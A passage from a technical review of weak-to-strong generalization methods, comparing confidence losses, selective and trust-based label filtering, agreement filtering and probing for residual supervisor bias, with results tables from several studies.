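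The same mechanism can also preserve the student's mistakes. If the supervisor gives the true class 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, the target is only 0.45, so the student stays wrong. Increasing α gradually helps because the target is still 0.72 when α is 0.2, so the weak label can correct the student before the student's own answers gain influence.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR across 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor. Overfitting also mattered less with the confidence loss. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR to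 plain training but only about 5 to the confidence loss.

Later results with open models are less consistent. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on soft labels from two supervisors. The datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR in per cent and includes the product confidence loss, whose target is the product of the two models.

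| Supervisor and dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Product confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | −15.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 44.6 |

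The confidence loss beat plain training in four of the six cases. With GPT-2's labels on BoolQ, it made the student less accurate than its supervisor. A team should therefore tune the loss on its own task before using it as the baseline.

The selective method in the last column decides for each question whether to use the weak label. Lang, Huang and Li use true labels from a different dataset to train the student to predict whether it knows the answer. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. Without this prediction, PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen supervisor fell from 44.6% to 21.1%, about the same as plain training.

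*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels that a strong model has revised still leaves some error, as training on the original weak labels does. The paper also describes an idealised procedure that would remove this error, but it may not be practical for real tasks.

### Methods that favour reliable labels

The second baseline should give more weight to labels that are likely to be right. This looked unpromising in 2023, when Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. The filtering helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

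Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student can still do well on inputs whose labels the team throws away, an effect they call coverage expansion. As with wrongly labelled inputs, a student that treats neighbours alike can't be wrong on a large group of left-out inputs without also getting many correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which training penalises. In the "incredible" and "horrible" example, the classifier built on a pretrained sentence model also did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither word.

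Wen and colleagues' AI agents found the confident-first method, which discards no labels. The student makes two passes over the most confident half of the labels, then three passes over all of them at half the learning rate. Its PGR on the chat task was 0.68, compared with the human researchers' best of 0.23. The method needs no true labels, so it suits a team that has only weak ones.

Another of the agents' methods gives some support to discounting very confident labels. It scores each example partly on whether similar examples have the same weak label and partly on whether the supervisor's confidence is close to about 0.89, on the reasoning that extremely confident labels may come from shortcuts. The student trains on the top-scoring half, and its PGR was 0.75. But the confidence preference is only one of four parts of the score, and it also penalizes the least confident labels, which the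 product loss weights most.

These scores may be somewhat inflated, since the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. A related method, which estimates and corrects errors in the weak labels, had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

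A team with true labels from a related dataset has a stronger option. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal state whether its answer is right. They then keep the weak labels with the highest scores. These are the students' accuracies, with the same number of training examples for each method:

| Labels used for training | OLMo 2 13B, multiple choice | Qwen3 14B, multiple choice | OLMo 2 13B, chess | Qwen3 14B, chess |
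|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Teacher's most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% | – | – |
| Highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% | 54.5% | 39.9% |

Trust scores brought three of these four students close to or above the result with true labels. On chess, the OLMo student remained 13 points behind. Choosing labels by the teacher's confidence or by agreement between teachers gave much smaller and less reliable gains.

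The selected chess puzzles were easier than average, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained students on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty. Matching the difficulty accounted for most of the gain for the smallest student (1.7 billion parameters), but the largest student scored lower with the matched sample (35.9%) than with an ordinary random sample (38.1%). Replacing the few supposedly wrong moves among the selected labels with the official answers slightly lowered the largest student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of puzzles. The method's weakness is that a trust function becomes less reliable when the task format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

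Agreement can be more useful when a team has many sources of labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several language models labelled each step, and the paper measured how far their labels agreed on that step and on similar steps. Training only on the 62% of labels with high agreement on both measures gave an F1 score of about 64% on an unfamiliar type of cell, almost the same as training on all the labels. Training only on steps where the labellers disagreed gave much worse results. But adding some of these steps back helped when the labellers agreed on similar steps, so low agreement doesn't always make a label useless. The labelling relied on the correct final answers, which a team with only weak labels wouldn't have.

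### Bias that remains inside the student

Even if an arm lowers the student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, the student may still have learned the pattern behind them. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the internal representations of debiased BERT models to detect whether every word of a hypothesis also appeared in the premise. One might expect this overlap to be harder to detect in a model that no longer relied on it.

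The information became easier to extract. The table covers models trained on MNLI. Compression is higher when a probe can extract the information more efficiently, and a value of 1 means the probe extracts nothing. The last column is the score on the HANS pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Compression | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
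| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with an overlap expert | 91.7% | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Example weights from a TinyBERT expert | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

The models that resisted the shortcut best in their answers also tended to encode it most clearly, possibly because a model has to recognise a misleading cue to answer against it. Similarly, in a weak-to-strong test, a student that rarely agrees with the supervisor's mistakes might still represent the supervisor's pattern, and further fine-tuning might make the student use it again.

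A student's representations can also yield more accurate answers than its outputs. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on true labels. It was 72% accurate on the original student models and 78% accurate on students fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably better than those fine-tuned students' own answers. Fine-tuning the students on true labels gave 82%.

A team with enough trusted labels can run both kinds of probe on each arm. One should predict the true answer, and the other should predict the supervisor's answer among inputs with the same true class, since otherwise it could succeed just by detecting the truth. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their probing data so that a probe couldn't gain from guessing the more common class. Balancing matters here too, because the supervisor's mistakes are the minority. The team can then compare the results with those for the untrained student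 and the plainly trained one to judge whether the product loss has made the supervisor's pattern harder or easier to find.
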